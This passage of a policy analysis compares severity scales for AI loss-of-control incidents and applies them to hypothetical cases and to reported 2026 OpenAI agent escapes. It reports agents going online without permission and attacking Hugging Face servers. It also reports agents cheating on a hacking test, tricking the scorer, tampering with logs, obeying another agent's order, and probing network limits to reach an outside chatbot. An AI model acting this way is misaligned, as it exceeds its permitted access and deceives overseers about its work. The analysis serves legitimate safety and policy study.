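Measurable harm first appears at level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Tkeshelashvili adds that in some fields it is too dangerous to wait for harm to appear. Both remarks fit the consequence view, which holds that the indicators matter because of what they lead to. But Kelly, their co-author, explains the concern by saying that national security means protecting "our society's ability to govern itself", which is much closer to the argument from self-determination.

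These levels describe the overall state of the risk, as a terrorism threat level does, so a government could move from level 2 to level 3 after several escapes like case A even if each was harmless. If one applies the levels to single cases, A is at level 2 if the agent got out through a route that someone forgot to close. It could be at level 4 if the agent hid its tracks and resisted shutdown. D fits level 4 better because it caused measurable harm, though one incident is hardly widespread. C shows none of the seven indicators on the facts given, so it stays at the baseline despite the $50 million.

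Case B is hard to place here too. It meets Verma's test for level 4 because nobody can reverse it. But the first description of level 5 requires harm at scale and the second requires misaligned goals, and B's systems govern well. So B, the only permanent loss of control among the four cases, can't reach the top level unless losing one's say counts as harm.

### Scales with room for lost rights

Some scales rate different kinds of harm separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to rate reports of AI incidents in 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Incidents with no reported harm also count as negligible, so case A would get the same grade as an escape that did trivial damage.

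The tracker's category of psychological harm could accommodate the view, which Barrett and colleagues attribute to Francesca Gomez, that losing control is itself a psychological harm. But a scale that relied on this category alone might rate A as more severe than B, because the engineers in A were anxious for nine days and the people of B may be content.

A scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group, can better accommodate B. Its highest level includes authoritarian lock-in and the complete abolition of rights, as well as more than a million deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly counts the collapse of democratic norms on a civilisational scale as catastrophic. Both are meant for global events, so a single country like B would presumably rank lower, but its grade would not depend on deaths or financial losses.

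*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint of its own and describes the steps toward it. People transfer important authority to AI systems, their influence weakens, they lose any realistic way to restore it, and the loss becomes permanent. The paper doesn't score these steps, but they would be useful to someone designing a scale. A country whose people have delegated a great deal but can still dismiss the systems is at an earlier step than one whose people can't, and a scale with only the endpoint couldn't show that the first country was getting closer to it.

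### Actual damage only

The simplest design grades an incident by the damage it did:

grade = s(L)

Here L is the actual damage in dollars, and s is the score from Stix and colleagues' formula, set to 0 when there is no damage. C and D score 52, and A and B score 0. This is the right scale for someone adding up the year's losses, because it doesn't require estimating a probability or assigning a dollar value to control.

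The most obvious fault of a scale based only on resulting harm is that companies have little reason to report events that score 0. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that for most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it does harm, and that developers have the least incentive to report it. If reporting depends on confirmed harm, the developer may also never learn of harm that happened on someone else's computers.

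The ratio of disasters to harmless escapes can sometimes show that reports are missing, but only after disasters have happened. If only about one escape like A in a hundred ends in disaster, a register that lists several disasters and hardly any harmless escapes is probably incomplete.

Better reporting wouldn't change the 0 for B. One could test whether someone who proposes a damage-only scale really accepts it by asking her to grade a military coup that made a country richer and injured nobody. If she grades it above 0, she either thinks that losing a say matters in itself or expects the generals to do damage later. She could add the expected damage to her scale, but counting the loss of a say in itself would require a different scale.

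### Actual plus expected damage

Someone with the consequence view can grade danger as well as damage:

grade = s(L + E)

E is the expected damage still to come. When the agent in A escapes, E is $50 million and the grade is 52. After the shutdown, the grade falls to 0 if the developer has fixed the fault. If the fault remains and the chance of another escape is 5 per cent, as assumed earlier, the grade is still 43. So this design can give a near miss a substantial grade after it is over, but only if it could happen again.

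If the agent in D causes the $50 million loss within an hour of escaping and remains as dangerous as the agent in A, L and E add up to $100 million, and D scores 54 until the shutdown. Afterwards it scores 52, the same as C.

Scoring B also requires assuming what disastrous government would cost the country, here $1 trillion. With the chance of nearly 10 per cent over a century assumed earlier, E is about $95 billion and B scores 74, the highest grade of the four. If good government were guaranteed, B would score 0.

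The author also has to decide whether to subtract benefits. If B's systems make the country $20 billion a year richer, the gain over a century is $2 trillion, about 20 times the expected damage. There is then no net loss to grade. If she ignores benefits, she also has to grade ordinary delegation. The bill-paying system that costs its owner $500,000 a year in errors would score 39, although it replaced clerks who cost four times as much.

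The most common error with this design is probably leaving the forecast in the sum after the outcome is clear. Suppose that before D's loss the company thought it 50 per cent likely and recorded an expected damage of $25 million. If nobody deletes that figure when the loss occurs, the company counts $75 million instead of $50 million. The mistake is hard to notice on this scale because it raises the grade only from 52 to 53. The company can check for it by changing the earlier odds on paper, which should not affect the grade once the loss has happened.

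A related mistake is to apply the formula before accounting for probability. The $5 billion disaster in A would score 66, and multiplying that score by the 1 per cent chance gives 0.7. Calculating the expected damage and then applying the formula gives 52. The second method is correct if the aim is to compare expected costs.

The design also depends on guesses about very unlikely outcomes. If the escape in A had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to human extinction, the formula's $550 trillion for extinction would add $550 million to the expected damage, and A would score 59 or more, above C. With a one-in-a-billion chance, extinction would add only $550,000, which scores 39 by itself. Nobody can tell which chance is right by looking at one escaped agent. An author who includes extinction may therefore raise the alarm over every minor incident. One sign of this is that her grades change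 when she revises her opinion about extinction but hardly change when the facts of the incident do.

### A separate term for lost control

On the in-itself view, lost control should add something even when no danger remains. The author could multiply the number of people who lost control, n, by the degree of the loss, g, which runs from 0 to 1, and by its duration in years, t. She then needs a weight, w, to convert the result into dollars:

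grade = s(L + w × n × g × t)

Neither the laboratory experiments nor the court awards provide a weight that would suit a whole country, so the author has to choose one. Suppose she picks $1,000 for each person who completely loses control for a year. If 200 employees had authority over the agent in A, their loss over nine days comes to about five person-years, or $4,900, and A scores 25. In B, suppose 30 million voters lose half of the control that matters to them, and she counts 50 years of it. That comes to 750 million person-years, or $750 billion, and B scores 81. The loss in B is permanent, so she has to stop counting at some point or give later years less weight.

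C still scores 52, but so does D, because $4,900 is negligible next to $50 million. The design therefore fails anyone who adopted it to grade D above C. Raising D by one point would take about $20 million more, which for five person-years means a weight of about $4 million per person-year. At that weight, the loss in B would cost about $3,000 trillion, more than five times the figure for human extinction, and B would score 105 on a scale that stops at 100.

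A single weight can't make the escape in D matter visibly without making B worse than everybody dying. The author could use two weights, one for operators who lose control of a system and one for people who lose a say in their own affairs. That would be reasonable, since the losses are so different, but she would have to justify a very high weight for the operators' loss, which is the weaker case for the in-itself view.

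The multiplication also gives small annoyances high grades if they affect enough people. Suppose a music app ignores its users' settings for one day, and 500 million people lose a thousandth of the control that matters to them. That adds up to 1,370 person-years, or $1.37 million, and a grade of 42. The escape in A, which could have brought down a payment network, scored 25. To check for this problem, the author can sort past incidents by grade and see whether faults in very popular products outrank everything else.

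She could raise A's grade by saying that the public lost some control too, because no court could have had the agent shut down. If 30 million people lost a thousandth of their control for nine days, A would score 40. But a thousandth is as arbitrary for the public in A as for the music app's users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concedes that there is no agreed single measure of society's capacity to control AI systems, and the degree of one person's control is no easier to measure.

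The weight given to loss of control itself may already include expected damage if the scale's author sets it by asking people what they would pay to prevent an agent from escaping. She can test this by asking what they would pay if the agent couldn't possibly harm anyone. If the second amount is much lower, most of the first was for avoiding expected damage.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for whether people handed over control willingly or whether they can take it back. Without a rule for these factors, a company that lets a machine pay its bills overnight would add to its severity grade every night.

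### A minimum grade

An author who doesn't want to price control can instead decide that every confirmed loss of control gets at least a certain grade, m:

grade = the larger of s(L) and m

If the minimum score is 30, which is the score for about $26,000 of damage, A and B score 30, while C and D still score 52.

The rules that Gomez and colleagues propose for escalating AI incidents work much like this. Their framework sorts incidents into those that need an international response, those that merit an alert and those that officials can discard. Most incidents have to pass tests of severity and cross-border spread. Three kinds of event go straight to an international response, even if no one has confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's weights leaving the developer's systems without permission, and the developer losing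 control. A and D would therefore qualify on the first day, while C would go through the ordinary tests.

The rule works only as well as its definition of lost control. Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents and classified one as loss of control. In that incident, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. The framework produced only an alert. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, name loss of control as one of the areas where definitions are weakest.

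A broad definition would set off many alarms over trivial events. The agent that bought something without permission acted against its user's wishes. If the purchase cost $30, it would score 10 on damage alone, but the minimum would raise it to 30, the same score as a $26,000 purchase. In such a register, a large share of the entries would sit at exactly the minimum, and readers couldn't tell which of them were dangerous. This is part of what worries Stix and colleagues when they warn against "crying wolf".

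If the minimum grade is high, companies may avoid confirming that they lost control. An inspector would then find many suspected losses that companies never finished investigating. Aviation authorities have faced a similar problem with near misses, and international rules call for investigating them without assigning blame. A regulator could do the same for harmless escapes by separating the grade from any penalty.

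The minimum is also the same for A and B, although one loss is permanent and affects a whole people. A scale's author who thinks this is wrong can set a much higher minimum for permanent losses of self-government. The MIT FutureTech scale in effect does this by including authoritarian lock-in at its highest level.

Taking the larger of two grades avoids double counting, but D then scores the same as C, because its damage already exceeds the minimum. MIT FutureTech similarly told its experts to use the highest level if an event could cause several types of harm. Gomez and colleagues had this problem with two of their ten incidents, one involving sexualised deepfakes and the other psychological harm from chatbots. Both reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine these ratings.

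Repeated incidents cause the same problem. Forty harmless escapes in a year would appear as forty minor events, each graded 30. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a cause and grade the group, as EU rules already require financial companies to do when their computer systems fail. If all forty escapes used the same unrepaired route, the group should get a higher grade than any single escape.

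### Two grades side by side

An author can also report damage and control separately. The damage grade would be s(L), and the control grade might look like this:

- 0: people kept control throughout.
- 1: they lost control of a system but had a clear way to regain it.
- 2: they lost control of a system and, at least for a time, had no clear way to regain it.
- 3: a population's say over its own affairs has shrunk, but it could realistically restore it.
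- 4: a population has permanently lost its say.

Grades 3 and 4 follow the steps in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Someone could refine the control grade with the four separate questions Gomez and colleagues use to assess whether harm is reversible: whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. A developer might manage the first two in an afternoon but need years for the last.

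A's control grade is 2 if the author records the worst point of the incident. D also gets 2, C gets 0 and B gets 4. The table compares all five designs under the assumptions above.

| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual damage only | 0 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Actual plus expected damage, on the first day | 52 | 74 | 52 | 54 |
| Actual plus expected damage, after the agent is off and the fault repaired | 0 | 74 | 52 | 52 |
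| Separate term for lost control, at $1,000 per person-year | 25 | 81 | 52 | 52 |
| Minimum grade of 30 | 30 | 30 | 52 | 52 |
| Two grades (damage / control) | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 52 / 0 | 52 / 2 |

C gets the same damage grade in every row because it involves ordinary damage and no loss of control. B's grade ranges from 0 to 81, and its grade of 74 would fall to 0 if good government were certain. D is clearly worse than C only while D's agent is loose or when control is graded separately.

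The two-grade design records A without exaggerating it and B without inventing an equivalent amount of damage, but it doesn't rank them against C. A minister with enough money to prevent only one of B and C still has to decide how much damage is as bad as a control grade of 4. If she always goes by the damage grade because its units are familiar, the design works like the damage-only scale. An auditor can check for this by looking at whether a control grade has ever changed how a regulator spent money or which company it inspected.

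Adding a damage grade of 52 to a control grade of 2 gives a meaningless sum, because the first is a logarithm of dollars and the second is a position in a list. Rescaling the grades to match would bring back the problem of choosing a weight. The sum could also count the same danger twice if the control grade is high partly because the escaped system is dangerous and the damage grade already includes expected damage.

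Grade 3 is hard to apply in practice, because a population whose say shrinks over twenty years may never have an incident to report. Gomez and colleagues call such harms, which continue with no clear beginning or end, "standing conditions". They borrow a solution from banks, which track fraud losses and act when these exceed a set tolerance. For AI, they suggest that companies agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and report any sudden rise or steady increase. Regulators could similarly track how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, or whether a ministry could still work without it. Setting the tolerance would be another value judgement, and if companies set their own, a slow decline could become the accepted baseline.

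### What the shape of a scale leaves open

A severity scale may not reveal which view its author holds. For example, the consequence view can justify a minimum grade for a harmless escape just as well as the in-itself view can, even though that grade applies whether or not any damage follows.

Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for responding to some events before anyone has confirmed harm. There is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. All three concern what could happen next. They model their approach on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. That rule does not imply that one case is as bad as an epidemic.

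Under the consequence view, officials who can't tell during an emergency which escapes are dangerous could assign every escape like A the average expected damage of $50 million, which sets the minimum grade at 52. With a fixed minimum, they wouldn't have to argue with the developer about whether a particular agent was a threat. Someone with the in-itself view might also choose 52 because she thinks losing control of such an agent is as bad as losing $50 million.

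The two authors would disagree if they learned that the agent's password for the payment network had expired and that it could have done no other damage. On the consequence view, the reason for this grade would be gone, and the official may keep the minimum only because investigators can't check every password in time. On the in-itself view, the grade should stand, because people still lost control of the agent.

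They would also react differently to a long record of safe escapes. If each escape had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of a thousand in a row ending safely would be about 1 in 23,000. After such a run, an official with the consequence view should lower the minimum, unless newer agents are more dangerous than the ones in the record. An official with the in-itself view would have no reason to lower it, because a thousand safe endings don't make any of the losses of control smaller.

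Other designs are just as ambiguous. An author who cares only about damage might use people, degree and duration as a rough substitute for probabilities that nobody can estimate, since a system that affects more people for longer can usually do more harm. An author who believes that B is a terrible harm might still write a damage-only scale for her company because she thinks parliaments and courts should deal with political losses. A scale should therefore state the reason for each minimum or weight, so that anyone revising it knows what evidence would justify a change.

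## Two incidents of 2026 graded both ways

The four invented cases include every figure a grader needs, but real incidents rarely do. For two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, a grader has to fill in many of the details. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This resembles case D, though the known damage is much smaller. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and staff stopped the run. This is close to case A, except that it lasted hours instead of nine days.

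### The July attack

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran with fewer safeguards than its public models because the company wanted to see what they could do. They were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they got online, left messages for one another on an internal service, and searched other companies' computers for help with the test. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

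OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the record. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their answers, and some tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

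OpenAI lost control of its agents, which it could no longer keep to their task or off the internet. Hugging Face lost sole control of part of its business, because the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and gained administrator-level access to several groups of them.

How long the loss lasted depends on when one starts counting. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI's loss lasted at least 12 days, from 8 July, when the agents got back online after a repair, to 20 July, when the company connected them to the attack. Counted from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, it lasted 55 days. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related problem on 5 July didn't know what the signs meant.

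Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The documented damage is modest. The agents obtained some private data and login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging, and a second OpenAI model copied private test data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, later updated, that the agents had also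 used four accounts on four other services. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI's own customers lost no data.

Nobody has published what the attack cost Hugging Face. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate it, but the total is unknown. The extent of the problem is also unclear. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, beginning on 26 June, so they didn't examine the first month of unauthorised internet access. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

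### The event of 20 September

The second agent's task was to find obscure information without live internet access. When its searches failed, it began testing its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent tried out the chatbot with a simple question about France and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task.

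OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to California's complaint, but the automatic stop didn't work. Staff ended the run by hand two hours later, according to the complaint, or two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI lost control of one agent, and no one else lost control of anything. The chatbot's owner received 19 requests it hadn't agreed to.

The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But the wider pause may have been shorter, because Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the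 decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer.

No one has documented any damage outside OpenAI, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the company's monitoring was. METR and Redwood Research later reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

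### The grades

The grades below use Stix and colleagues' dollar formula. Several inputs are assumptions, because no one has published the real figures.

If the July attack cost Hugging Face $1 million in repairs and staff time, it scores 41 for actual damage. The September event had no significant cost for anyone outside OpenAI, so it scores 0. Both costs are far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues begin to call an event a real loss of control, and they would call both events deviations.

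The estimate of expected damage uses the risk on 12 July, when the agents' access to Hugging Face was spreading. Many other organisations use its models and data, so a destructive agent might have harmed far more people than Hugging Face's staff. If there was a 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion loss, as in case A, the expected loss was $50 million. Adding the $1 million of actual damage gives $51 million and a grade of 52.

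The evidence for the 1 per cent is thin and mixed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. But OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action and then went ahead because another agent told it to. Agents passing orders to one another like this might have done something much worse without any of them planning it.

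The estimate for the September event is slightly better because there is now a record to compare it with. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Taken at face value, these statements suggest that about one loss of control in 80 becomes an attack on that scale. One-eightieth of $1 million is $12,500, which scores 28.

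That record can't include disasters that haven't happened. Suppose the September agent also had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $5 billion loss. The chance is lower than in July because the agent had reached only one outside service and OpenAI had noticed almost at once. This adds $500,000 to the expected damage and raises the grade to 39. Nearly all of the expected damage then comes from an outcome that nobody has observed. The expected damage from that agent fell to zero once staff stopped the run.

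For the control term, suppose again that 200 employees had authority over the agents and that losing it completely for a year costs each of them the equivalent of $1,000. This adds about $6,600 for the 12 days in July and $57 for September. If 500 people at Hugging Face also lost complete control of their work for two and a half days, that would add another $3,400, which still wouldn't change the July grade.

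| Design | July attack | 20 September event |
|---|---|---|
| Actual damage only | 41 | 0 |
| Actual plus expected damage, during the event | 52 | 39 |
| Actual damage plus a term for lost control | 41 | 12 |
| Minimum grade of 30 | 41 | 30 |
| Two grades (damage / control) | 41 / 1 or 2 | 0 / 1 |

The control grade for July is uncertain because the scale doesn't account for a company that could regain control but didn't know it needed to. Grade 2 is for a loss of control with no clear way, at least for a time, to regain it. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its monitoring raised the alarm, so it had a way to regain control all along, which supports a grade of 1. But OpenAI couldn't use it until it knew there was a problem, so there is also a good argument for 2.

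The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels also depend on how an incident is classified. The July attack combines at least two of the indicators, deception and taking resources without permission, which puts it at level 3. The September event is at level 1 if a training run counts as a controlled test, or level 2 if contacting a real chatbot counts as real use.

### Which inputs matter most

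| Change in one input | July attack | 20 September event |
|---|---|---|
| Count the developer's response costs as damage | 41 → 45 to 49 | 0 → 47, if the pause cost $10 million |
| Multiply the chance of a $5 billion loss by 100 | 46 → 59 | 33 → 45 |
| Multiply the weight on lost control by 1,000 | 41 → 47 | 12 → 32 |
| Count the loss of control from its earliest date | 41 → 41 | No change |

The second row runs from 0.1 to 10 per cent for July and from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent for September. The last row compares 12 days with 55 days. OpenAI and its critics care a great deal about when the company should have noticed, but that date hardly affects a grade based on dollars.

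The largest change comes from the first row. A company that pauses its training after a harmless escape loses money, and a grader who counts that money as damage will grade the September event almost as high as the July attack with its investigation included. The same grader would have given the September event 0 if OpenAI had ignored the escape and carried on, so this way of grading penalizes caution. It is better to leave out costs that a developer chooses to bear, and to count what it cost Hugging Face to clean up after an attack it had no part in.

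The pause is still evidence of how OpenAI saw the risk. The company gave up about six to 11 days of work on its best models after an event that hurt nobody. Someone who holds the consequence view will say that OpenAI must have expected carrying on with the gap in its controls to do more harm than losing that work. Someone who holds the in-itself view could say that OpenAI valued control itself enough to give up the work. But the company was also facing a state investigation and demands for new laws, so the pause may partly reflect a wish to protect its reputation.

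### How people described the seriousness

OpenAI called the July attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot", a term that presents it as a sign of danger to come. The company also wrote that its models are approaching capabilities that "could allow for real loss of control", which implies that the July attack wasn't one. Yet if California is right, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to the state. The company seems to use "loss of control" in two senses, for future systems that nobody could stop and for agents that slip out of a test.

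OpenAI's description of the September event fits safety engineering even better. The company said that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. It called the event a gap in its controls and later said it had contained the event. It didn't claim that anyone had been harmed.

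Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, sounded more puzzled than injured. He said the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face had a complaint whatever the repairs cost, because the agents entered its systems without permission, like the stranger who entered the house in the trespass example. The agents also copied private data, which makes their intrusion worse than the stranger's nap.

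Officials mostly pointed to the risk of damage. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He says stories about rogue AI miss the point, because the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. He also thinks critical infrastructure could be at risk and that the danger of future harm is unknown, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He treats the losses of control as evidence that OpenAI was careless. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

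Three state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws also spoke of a warning shot. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they say much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably keep their models from going rogue. But President Trump thinks AI fears are overblown, according to Condon, and said after the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

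Critics disagreed about whether control was the right subject. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, says he will celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk". He is complaining about a risk he never agreed to, and his complaint would hold even if nothing ever happened to him. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the phrase "loss of human control". She thinks people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task that the developers had set. She may well be right about the cause, but the European definition covers any case in which people can no longer direct a model, whatever the cause.

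None of these people described the loss of control as a harm in itself. This is only weak evidence against the in-itself view, because after a cyberattack most people talk about the next one. But it suggests that a severity scale based on danger would match how both companies, the officials and most critics discussed the events.

### Whether anyone had to report them

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the July attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta also did not meet the threshold.

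This is because most of the law's categories require injury, death or enormous losses, which leaves the clause on deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted in July that it applied, partly because nobody had then said whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The August finding of log tampering, published 16 days after Snow spoke, makes deception easier to argue. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet when there was little financial loss and no injury. They want developers to report losses of control even when no harm follows, because governments need the information.

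OpenAI's published accounts of the July attack don't mention a report to any European authority, and press coverage of the September event doesn't mention a filing in Europe or California. An automated OECD monitor classified the July attack as an incident, not a hazard, because the attack had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). A language model wrote the entry, which the OECD says doesn't represent its official views.

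California is now relying on general business law instead. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies it is suing, the penalties would total $400,000, well below the lowest estimate of what the July investigation cost.

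OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to require monitoring for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The July attack fits that description. The September event probably doesn't, because the agent used a chatbot that was open to everyone.
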